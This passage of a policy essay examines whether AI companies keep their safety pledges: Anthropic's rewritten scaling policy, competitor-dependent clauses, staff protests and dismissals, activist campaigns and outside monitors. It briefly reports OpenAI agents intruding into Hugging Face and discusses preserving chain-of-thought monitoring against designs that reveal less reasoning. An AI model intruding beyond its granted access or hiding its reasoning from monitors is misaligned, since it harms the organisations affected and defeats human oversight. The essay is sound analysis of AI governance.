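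Critics disputed both Anthropic's reasons for the change and its description of it. Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer that it would have been more accurate for Anthropic to say it "will not" commit to something alone than that it "cannot". He accepted that withholding a model achieves little if a rival releases an equally dangerous one, but he thought the company had abandoned the clear principle that developers should not build what they cannot confidently make safe.

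Others focused on what the old policy had led people to believe. In an online discussion of *responsible scaling policy v3*, one commenter argued that if Anthropic had always meant its pledge to depend on its rivals' behaviour, it could have said so in the pledge. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) concluded that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remained, because the company promises to make a good argument for safety and then judges that argument itself.

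*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, was more favourable. GovAI preferred a company that was honest about its limits to one that kept a commitment on paper but would not follow it. It also valued the new risk reports, though it noted that they still depended largely on what Anthropic chose to report. It worried most that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

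### What the new public goals have produced

Anthropic has met several of its new goals, but the goals differ greatly in difficulty. According to its roadmap (Anthropic, 2026), the company had launched two ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on its policies for keeping users' data by April 2026. It had only promised to start the projects and write the report, so meeting these goals is little evidence that its models became safer.

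The jailbreak target that Anthropic met in October was harder because it required solving a research problem. The company compared its automated system's results with those of outsiders, whom it had offered rewards between April and September for getting past its filters on biological weapons. The roadmap seems to have given staff a reason to finish the work, though they might have built a tool this useful without a public target.

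Anthropic's policy contains a weak protection against abandoning goals. The company commits to trying not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot meet it. Critics can quote this commitment if Anthropic weakens a target, but the company can still weaken one for other reasons, such as a new understanding of the risks.

Later revisions have strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April 2026 Anthropic allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company accountable, to request outside reviews of risk reports, and required the trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. In July it committed to disclosing when it had removed material from a public report. But in the same revision it stopped promising to share completely unredacted reports with all staff who had normal security clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees and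 to give the others a version with minimal redactions, so fewer employees can check whether the public has received a fair account. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth as reasons for the change.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Developers had made their safeguards depend on their rivals before the 2026 rewrite. Anthropic added such a clause in October 2024, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind included their own in their 2025 frameworks. Even Anthropic's 2023 pledge had an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

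| Policy | When the clause applies | What the company may or must do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards | It may lower its own safeguards in that area | It confirms the facts, announces the change, judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully and stays more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | It may decide not to adopt its own | No detailed conditions |
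| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival reaches, or is about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards | It may lower its own safeguards | It acknowledges the overall risk and presses the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It has a clear lead, or all its close rivals have strong safeguards | It must delay until it can make a strong case for safety, or match its rivals | The duty to delay for a stronger safety case ends if it loses its lead |

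OpenAI's clause is the most demanding of the three that allow a company to lower its safeguards. OpenAI must tell the public when it uses the clause, and it must remain more careful than the rival. But if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet that second condition with very modest ones. The requirement that overall risk not rise meaningfully is a better protection in principle, though OpenAI itself judges whether it has been met. Google DeepMind's clause gives critics less basis for a challenge because it does not specify how the company would justify a change.

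Anthropic's 2024 policy required it to keep its safeguards when it was unsure about its rivals, and let it lower them only if a rival's conduct gave it a reason to. The 2026 version allows the company to continue when it is unsure. It must delay only if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, or strong evidence that every close competitor is being careful. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

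A single careless developer can also release the others from their promises. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are about to build equally dangerous models, and one rival has poor safeguards. Neither of Anthropic's duties to delay would apply, because it is not clearly in the lead and its competitors are not all careful. Yet the public would most want somebody to slow down in this situation. Anthropic may still pause under its policy, as it made clearer in April 2026, but it does not have to.

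These duties apply only to "highly capable" models, those that pass a threshold for automating AI research. In the February version, a model passed if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity.

In July, Anthropic clarified the threshold again. If AI progress would have slowed to half its former pace without help from AI, and AI tools only restore that pace, the model does not pass the threshold, even though the tools have doubled the speed of progress. Anthropic argued that such a trend might continue unchanged, whereas it wanted the threshold to capture the start of a dramatic acceleration.

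In November METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Under the July wording, a comparison of progress with and without AI's help would not by itself be enough to pass the threshold. Anthropic may have good technical reasons for its definition, but it was still deciding what the threshold meant as its models approached it. Its abandoned promise about level 4 had been meant to prevent this.

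### What a revision costs

In the worked example, a company that could revise its pledge at a cost of 4 would keep the pledge if keeping it cost 3 and revise it if keeping it cost 6. Anthropic's record fits this pattern. It introduced the level 3 safeguards at what it considered a reasonable cost, and it removed the promise to pause. A pause could have lost it its place among the leading developers.

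Anthropic's two decisions fit a profit motive, but they also fit Kaplan's explanation that a pause by one company would make the world less safe. An outsider cannot tell from the decisions alone whether the company was worried about losing revenue, influence over safety or both.

The formal process for revising the policy is simple and requires no agreement from anyone outside Anthropic. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer, who also oversees compliance with the policy, was Kaplan at the time of the rewrite.

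Most of the penalty must therefore be damage to the company's reputation, and that damage depends partly on what other companies do. Anthropic still ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's index five months after the rewrite, although the reviewers criticised it for weakening its commitments. Since Anthropic's closest rivals had weakened theirs too, a customer or employee who disapproved had few better alternatives. If every revision makes the next company's revision less embarrassing, the penalty of 4 in the worked example might fall to 3 and then 2.

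Anthropic hoped its safety policy would encourage rivals to make similar commitments, a process it calls a "race to the top". It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. If so, the original pledge may have changed its rivals' conduct as well as its own. But companies that copy each other's promises may also copy revisions that weaken them, as GovAI fears.

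The cost of revising a pledge also depends on whether anyone notices. Suppose an openly announced revision costs the company 4. If the company mentions the change only in a long technical document, critics may be angrier when they find it, and the company might lose 8. But if they have only a one-in-four chance of finding it, the expected cost is 2, and the company would abandon even the pledge that cost 3 to keep. Anthropic recorded its decision to drop the promise about level 4, but the summary on its website did not mention it.

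Anthropic could make its remaining commitments harder to abandon by requiring someone other than its managers and board to approve any weakening of the policy. It has taken a small step in this direction by giving the trust a say in outside reviews, but the trust cannot veto changes to the policy.

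## Whether staff hold a company to its word

Like outsiders, employees cannot veto a change to a safety policy, but they can raise the company's cost of making one. In the worked example, the company revised its pledge because keeping it cost 6 and revising it cost 4. If a revision also drove away researchers whose departure cost the company 3, revising would cost 7. Breaking the pledge quietly would still cost 10 at an even chance of detection, so the company would keep the pledge. Employees also make detection more likely, because they see breaches that outsiders cannot.

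A pledge can create this pressure by changing who works for the company. In field experiments with online workers, Vanessa Burbano found that people asked for less pay after learning that an employer was socially responsible (*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, 2016). A safety pledge may similarly attract researchers who worry about AI.

Staff can cite a company's published safety policy in internal disputes. An engineer who wants to delay a release can point to a test that the policy requires, which a manager will find harder to dismiss than a private worry. The people who run the tests and write the reports also have a reason to defend the policy, because some of them may lose their jobs if the company drops it.

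### What staff need

Staff have little influence if the company can easily replace them, but experienced AI researchers are scarce. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that the companies respond to criticism partly because they fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and recruit talent. Wiblin is calling for more pressure of this kind, so he has a reason to emphasise its successes.

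Staff also need to be free to speak. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between promising never to criticise the company and risking equity they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision, and within days the company released former employees from it. The publicity changed OpenAI's conduct, but until then the agreements had discouraged the people who knew most from speaking.

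Finally, staff cannot object to what they do not know about. Anthropic circulated a draft federal AI bill privately, which according to Wiblin made it very hard for insiders to object. The draft would have overridden many state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part after the text leaked and critics attacked it. Since July 2026, Anthropic has also shared unredacted risk reports more narrowly, which has a similar effect.

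In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving an organisation and trying to change it from within. A credible threat to leave makes internal criticism more effective. But the people who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to leave, so it loses its most determined critics. If an AI company weakens a pledge and its most cautious researchers resign, fewer people may object to the next change.

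### Policies that new staff made real

András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) follows a government agency in a formerly communist country. The agency's managers adopted a formal budgeting procedure for show and kept dividing the money at their own discretion. To keep up the appearance of using the procedure, they hired newcomers, who turned out to believe in it. As the newcomers grew in number and influence, the agency began to follow the procedure in practice.

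*The Myth Incarnate* (Tim Hallett, 2010) describes a similar change at an American elementary school. The school had accepted accountability policies on paper, while teachers largely ran their classrooms as they liked. A new principal then enforced the policies and supervised the teachers closely. The teachers lost routines they relied on, became distressed and organised against her. The study suggests that people who start enforcing a neglected policy should expect resistance from colleagues who were comfortable with the neglect.

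Both studies concern public bodies, which do not lose customers to faster rivals when they follow their own rules. The people who put the policies into practice also gained authority over the work itself, which a safety team that can only advise may never get.

Talk of social responsibility can also make employees less willing to challenge their company. In *Conscience as control* (2013), Costas and Kärreman studied two management consultancies and found that such talk gave employees an idealised picture of their employer and tied their consciences, and their sense of who they wanted to be, to the firm. They suggest that employees may become cynical and keep their distance, or that the firm's good works may close off ethical questions about the rest of its business, which they call "ethical sealing".

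An AI researcher who thinks her employer is the most careful developer has a similar reason to stay and keep quiet when it weakens a pledge, since quitting or objecting may leave the technology to less careful people. Mowshowitz rates Anthropic's safety culture well above OpenAI's, but he has met Anthropic employees who assume the company will muddle through because it is more competent than its rivals. His impression comes from conversations, so it does not show how common the attitude is.

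### Google's weapons pledge

Google's employees won a pledge through protest and later tried to enforce it. In 2017 the company agreed to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Many employees learned of the contract in March 2018, when Gizmodo reported it. About 4,000 of them, roughly 5% of the workforce of Google's parent company, eventually signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They asked him to cancel the contract and publish a policy that Google would never build warfare technology. They appealed partly to the company's values and its motto, "Don't be evil". About a dozen employees resigned.

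In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Within a week, Pichai published a set of AI Principles that listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. He left open other military work, such as cybersecurity and training. The staff did not get the complete ban they wanted, but they had turned a vague motto into a pledge that ruled out specific uses.

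Google's conduct also changed. The Maven contract was initially worth about $9 million but was expected to grow to as much as $250 million a year, according to internal emails reported by The Intercept. Without the protest, Google would probably have continued the work. In October 2018 it also withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. But Google also lacked some of the necessary government certifications, and observers considered Amazon the favourite, so the withdrawal is weaker evidence than the size of the contract suggests. The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors.

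Employees had less success when they tried to use the new principles against later contracts. In April 2024 some occupied Google offices to protest Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google dismissed about 50 people, by the protesters' count, and said they had disrupted work. The following month about 200 employees of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, signed a letter asking it to end its military contracts, TIME reported. They argued that military work conflicted with the AI Principles. Google said it was following the principles.

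On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of AI applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Google promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but it no longer ruled out weapons. Some employees objected on internal message boards, but they did not organise a protest comparable to the one in 2018. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google a contract worth up to $200 million for advanced AI, although the old principles might have allowed that work too.

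The pledge had lasted more than six and a half years. Several things could explain why its removal met so little resistance. Google had cut 12,000 jobs in 2023 and dismissed the Nimbus protesters, giving employees reason to feel less secure. Some organisers of the earlier protests had left, which fits Hirschman's argument. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had also made military work more acceptable to many people in the industry. It is unclear which of these mattered most, but having the pledge in writing did not make up for employees' loss of bargaining power.

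### Resignations and the call for a slowdown

OpenAI's employees have used their bargaining power most effectively to defend their chief executive, Altman. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he returned within five days. The board's duty was to OpenAI's mission rather than its investors, but the employees accused it of undermining that mission. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned share sale. Staff pressure supports a safety pledge only if enough employees want the company to keep it.

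Jan Leike helped lead the safety research team to which OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power. He tried to get the company to support that research from within, then resigned in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Within two weeks he had joined Anthropic, a competitor whose pledges were stronger at the time, to continue similar research. His public criticism revealed a shortage of computing power that OpenAI had not disclosed, but the company's promise only became vaguer.

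In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of several companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that called for slower development of the most advanced AI so that safety research could catch up, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Jasmine Wang, the OpenAI researcher who coined the term "pacing", later put the number of signatories at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of all employees at the leading developers. If she was right, it was a larger share than had signed the Maven letter.

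Most companies had never promised to slow down, so the signatories had no pledge to enforce. Wang described them as asking the US government to act. That made the letter easier for their employers to accept, because a company can support a slowdown imposed on everyone without agreeing to slow down alone.

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned a few weeks later, days after METR published its report on OpenAI agents' intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. He publicly warned that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the idea of pacing, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Mowshowitz credits Coxon with encouraging others who had kept their worries private.

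Staff changed at least what the companies said, and Anthropic's six-week training delay in November may mean they also influenced its conduct. However, the intrusion, the letter, Coxon's resignation and growing public concern all came within a few months, so their effects are hard to separate. Amodei had also been writing about AI's dangers for years, so he might have called for a slowdown without the letter.

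David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI that autumn bears more directly on pledges, because his job had been to carry them out. He had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major releases. In his resignation essay, quoted by Mowshowitz, Robinson wrote that the companies were not nearly careful enough, and that laboratories should operate like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aircraft or reactor safety.

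Robinson thought rules would do too little without a safety culture; he was not accusing OpenAI of breaking a particular rule. His view is hard to reconcile with the idea that a written framework gradually changes a company. OpenAI had had a framework since 2023, and Robinson, who was responsible for its current text, did not think it had produced such a culture. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct". Employees could therefore still agree publicly with a departing critic, though doing so is easier than hiring the engineers Robinson wanted.

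Robinson left after OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework, taking with him much of the knowledge of what the old text meant. His successors may find it harder to argue about what the drafters intended. OpenAI argued about that intent when critics challenged its release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Wang, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three had argued for keeping AI systems open to inspection. Before answering, modern models often write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, which people can check for signs of misbehaviour. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve people's ability to check them.

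Over the summer, workers at several companies discussed new designs that could reason for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal, which Balesni discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He told the reporters that OpenAI had allowed him to speak with Greenblatt about it, and that he had removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, for which METR had hired Greenblatt.

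On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the story. Its security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some had set messages to disappear in their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to the Hindustan Times account, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same time a week later and dismissed them.

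OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), its research leaders described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

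The researchers deny leaking anything, as does Greenblatt. They say OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled. Korbak says managers told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. According to her account in the Financial Express, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting work and ignored her request to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI later said it had no problem with the access itself.

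Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). The timing and the differing explanations give that view some support, as does an earlier case. OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak, but he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with outsiders.

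Some evidence also supports OpenAI's account. A news report about a secret model design would lead many companies to investigate, and Anthropic also does not let its employees share model designs with METR. OpenAI had tolerated open criticism for some time. Korbak himself had written that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad that it let him say so. Mowshowitz acknowledges in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that employers also have legal reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal.

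Nobody outside OpenAI has seen enough to tell whether the three researchers disclosed confidential information, what else the investigation found, or whether their advocacy influenced the decision to fire them. The company may also have neither punished dissent nor uncovered serious misconduct. Balesni later said part of him hoped the cause was a badly run investigation combined with "paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

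The dismissals could make other employees more cautious. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, and he has an interest in the dispute. But employees who cannot tell which contact with an outsider led to a dismissal have reason to avoid all of it. Clear rules would reduce that fear even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three.

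### What happened after the researchers' letter

On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies. They asked the company to keep its September promise to bring outside evaluators into the company, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion with outside safety researchers. They also asked it to state clearly how employees may work with external organisations. In an internal memo, a research leader said the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations.

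Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it was sincere, so the memo reveals little about its intentions. He suggests that clear rules for contact with outsiders would be a better early test.

Korbak and Balesni had worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to pull back from METR, but on 16 November the company named METR as one of four organisations whose staff would work inside it as assessors. The letter may have made the plan more embarrassing to abandon, but OpenAI had made the promise before the dismissals and was already finalising contracts when it replied. It also linked the programme to an accord it had signed with the White House, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

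The programme's terms limit how much the assessors can learn from employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, and OpenAI has not approved that employee in advance, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that the arrangements will deepen over time.

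*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. These rules protect the company against rumours and mistakes. But under Apollo's terms, an employee who is not on the approved list and thinks OpenAI is breaking a pledge cannot discuss it in any detail with the assessors without the company finding out.

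## Whether campaigners, customers and investors punish broken pledges

People outside a company can also punish it for breaking a pledge, so that it loses more from misconduct than it would have without the pledge. For this to happen, someone has to notice the breach and object to it more strongly because of the pledge, and the company then has to lose something it values.

In the worked example, a company caught breaking its pledge loses 20, but the conduct itself may cause most of that loss. If a company would lose 15 for releasing an untested model without ever having promised to test, the promise adds only 5. With a 50% chance of detection, the promise adds 2.5 to the expected loss from misconduct, which will change few decisions. Even a clear promise may add nothing, since companies that missed their 2020 climate targets suffered no loss that researchers could detect.

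### Why people dislike hypocrites

Experiments suggest that misconduct looks worse when it follows a promise. Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009), in *Corporate Hypocrisy*, gave people conflicting information about what a company said about social responsibility and what it did. Participants thought the company more hypocritical if it announced its standards before misbehaving rather than afterwards, and the more hypocritical they thought it was, the less they liked it. The company could limit the damage by preparing people for bad news. The Seoul commitments may offer similar protection, since they include the caveat that the companies' approaches "may evolve".

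*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), by Jillian Jordan and colleagues, reports experiments on why hypocrisy bothers people. In the first, 619 participants read stories about misconduct such as cheating in an exam or taking drugs in sport. They thought better of a character who condemned the misconduct, but only when they did not know how that character behaved. In the second, condemning others improved a character's reputation more than claiming to behave well.

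People also judged a character more harshly for condemning illegal downloading while doing it than for falsely denying that they did it. But they thought no worse of "honest hypocrites", who condemned something but admitted sometimes doing it themselves, than of people who did the same thing and kept quiet, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. Admitting to a different, equally serious offence did not help. Jordan and colleagues conclude that people resent hypocrites much more for gaining a good reputation by deception than for failing to live up to their values.

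If people judge companies in the same way, a company that openly revises a pledge should suffer less than one that secretly breaks it, as the worked example assumes. Admitting that it had run some tests late may have protected Anthropic for the same reason. A company could then avoid most of the penalty for doing less than it pledged by being open about it, because people would be punishing concealment.

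Being candid about a pledge's limits may harm a company's reputation more at the start. Research by Huppert and colleagues (2023), summarised by SPSP, a society of social psychologists, found that people judge someone who admits to a nuanced moral position more harshly than a hypocrite. An AI company that promises to pause "unless our competitors continue" may therefore make a worse impression than one that promises to pause and later changes its mind. That would give companies a reason to promise too much.

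All these experiments measured opinions, and most were about individuals. Participants could dislike a fictional company without giving anything up, but a business that depends on an AI model has to find a replacement before it can punish the developer.

### Which companies campaigners target

Campaigners consider a company's prominence as well as its conduct when choosing targets. In *Shaming the Corporation*, Bartley and Child (2014) studied the campaigns against sweatshops in the American clothing and footwear industries and found that activists preferred to target large companies with prominent brands. A famous target brings more press coverage, so an obscure company may escape punishment for breaking the same promise.

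Media coverage also affects whether a company gives in. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, King (2008) examined boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of attention, especially if their reputation had already declined. According to the Kellogg School of Management, where he worked, King thinks modern boycotts work mainly by threatening a company's image.

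Investors react to boycotts to some extent. King's research found that share prices fall more when a boycott makes headlines, according to Northwestern University's Institute for Policy Research. McDonnell and Timothy Werner found that after a boycott, politicians returned a larger share of the company's donations, Congress invited its executives to appear less often, and the company won fewer government contracts.

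These studies cover boycotts over all sorts of conduct, so they show that public criticism can cost a company money, but not that it costs more when the company has broken a promise. Much of the pressure may also be temporary. King told the Institute for Policy Research that, with so many companies under attack, a targeted company might do better to "wait it out".

In *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, McDonnell, King and Soule (2015) followed 300 large American companies over a longer period, from 1993 to 2009, and found 210 boycotts, of which 22.4% ended in a concession. They put the rate in King's earlier sample at 25%, while NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think* reports that 53 of his 144 companies (37%) gave in. By all three figures, most companies refused.

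Companies that faced more boycotts and shareholder proposals were more likely to publish a social responsibility report or set up a board committee on the subject the following year. McDonnell and her co-authors tested whether these defensive measures later made companies more open to their critics, judging openness by how each company handled shareholders' proposals on social issues. A company could agree to a proposal, let shareholders vote on it, or ask the regulator for permission to exclude it.

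They combined these responses into a score between −1 and 1. If P is the number of proposals the company accepted, N the number it tried to exclude and V the total, the score is P(P − N)/V² when P is larger than N, N(P − N)/V² when N is larger, and zero when they are equal. A company that received ten proposals, accepted five, tried to exclude two and allowed a vote on three would score 5 × 3/100, or 0.15.

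The study matched 121 cases in which a company adopted a report or committee with 121 similar companies that did not. The adopters became more receptive to activists relative to the comparison companies, and the difference persisted four years later. Part of it arose because the comparison companies became less receptive. This is some of the best statistical evidence for the aspirational school, because the adopters were probably trying to protect their image, yet they became more willing to listen to activists than similar companies.

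However, the adopters' ratings for social responsibility did not improve relative to those of the comparison companies. McDonnell and colleagues used this result to argue that the companies had not simply become more responsible in general. It also means the study provides no sign that greater openness led the companies to treat workers or the environment better.

### When criticism leads companies to say less

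A company that listens to activists may also attract more demands. McDonnell, Soule and King (2017) argue in *Taking Aim* that activists concentrate on the most receptive companies, where they expect to win, and on the most resistant, which are easy to portray as villains. Companies in the middle attract less attention. A manager who wants to escape activists' attention might therefore avoid both open hostility and ambitious promises.

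Carlos and Lewis (2018) found that some companies keep quiet even about their achievements. Their paper, *Strategic Silence*, studied American companies in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, which certifies strong environmental and social performance. Some did not mention their certification, although it could help them only if people knew about it. Companies with more reason to fear accusations of hypocrisy were more likely to stay silent. An oil company that announced its certification after a spill, for example, would invite journalists to compare the two.

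Staying silent protects the company from embarrassment, but it also leaves critics with no statements to cite against it. The problem gets worse if campaigners attack only companies that have made promises, because a company with a detailed safety policy then faces complaints about each lapse, while one that never published a policy faces none.

Criticism does not always have this effect. In *Keeping Up Appearances*, McDonnell and King found that companies targeted by boycotts increased their social activity and their claims about it, especially if they already had a reputation for virtue. A company under attack may need to repair its image, whereas one that has escaped notice has more to gain from silence.

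AI companies can avoid criticism by making their promises vaguer instead of abandoning them. xAI's coding model was easy to fault only because the company had set a numerical limit on lying. Campaigners who want specific pledges therefore have a reason to criticise vague ones at least as severely.

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The fullest public attempt to hold an AI company to a safety pledge concerned Google. In Seoul in May 2024, the company had agreed to assess its models' risks before deployment, report publicly on their capabilities and limitations, and explain how outsiders such as governments took part in the assessments, "if at all". The commitments, as reproduced by AGORA, allow companies to withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, and they set no deadline for publishing the results.

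On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, and within days offered it to all its free users without publishing a model card. Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that the company had already run safety tests and would publish a card when the model left its experimental phase. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had also promised this kind of reporting in a code of conduct drawn up by the G7 group of large economies.

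Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". On 28 April it added 17 pages on specific tests, reporting significant but not yet dangerous improvements in hacking and other areas. The new pages mentioned outside testers without naming them. Google published a longer technical report in late June.

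*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) describes a letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published on 29 August. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, organised the letter, and 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed it, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. They accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders that tested each model and give the dates of the tests.

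Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks". It told TIME that the model's testers included the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that examines advanced AI, and companies such as Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But Google had given the institute access only after the public release.

The accusations differ in strength. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of its promise to assess risks before deployment. That limited wording is fair, because Google says it ran tests before the release, and publishing the results late does not prove otherwise. The Seoul text also calls for outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so Google could argue that it did not have to show the model to the institute before release.

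PauseAI's other complaint is stronger. Google had promised to explain what role governments played in its assessments, but in April it did not answer Fortune's direct question about the institute. It answered more than five months after the release, when a letter from parliamentarians was about to appear. This fits the theory of entrapment, since critics quoted Google's promise and the company then disclosed information it had withheld.

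Google disclosed more about outside testing when it announced its next major release, Gemini 3, in November 2025. It said it had given the institute early access, and it named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside assessors. The letter may have contributed, but Google had also had seven months of bad press about its documentation, and new European rules on advanced models had begun to apply that August. The improvement was incomplete. In February 2026 Google argued that its existing evaluations covered an updated version of Deep Think, much as it had earlier argued that an experimental model did not yet need a model card.

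Other companies had done as badly or worse. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, as long as Google had taken, and in August xAI had still published none for Grok 4, which it had released in July. Joseph Miller, PauseAI's director in Britain, said his group had chosen Google because DeepMind's headquarters are in London. Campaigners could influence a company there with the help of British politicians, whereas xAI had less reason to care what they thought.

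### Who monitors AI companies' pledges

A few non-profits and journalists do most of this monitoring. The Midas Project runs Watchtower, a website that records changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Its staff compare each version of a policy with the last, look for gaps between the policy and a model's safety report, and ask the company to explain. The Midas Project has also accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI law. METR's index covers which companies have published a framework and what each framework contains, but not whether the company has followed it. Other groups, including the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, grade the companies.

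Outside monitors can see whether a document exists and how its wording has changed. They can also see some test results, which is how the Midas Project caught the jump in Deep Think's performance. They cannot see how much computing power a safety team receives or how well a company protects its model weights. Google's missing model card therefore became news within about two weeks, while OpenAI's failure to provide the computing power it had promised came out only after ten months, through people with inside knowledge of the company.

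Comparing policies can still reveal a lot. Gallagher found that Anthropic had written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's law just before it took effect. The framework is much thinner than the *Responsible Scaling Policy* and ties no binding safeguards to its risk levels. Anyone who read only the voluntary policy would have misunderstood what Anthropic could legally be held to.

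METR sees more than most monitors because companies give it access, for instance to investigate the intrusion into Hugging Face. But it depends on them for that access, and a company can refuse to work with it again. Companies can't cut off the Midas Project in the same way, because it works from public documents. If there were only one kind of monitor, companies would find it easier to hide what they do.

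### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Small monitors are also vulnerable to legal demands. In August 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed documents from several of its critics as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk, a co-founder who was trying to block its conversion into a more conventional business.

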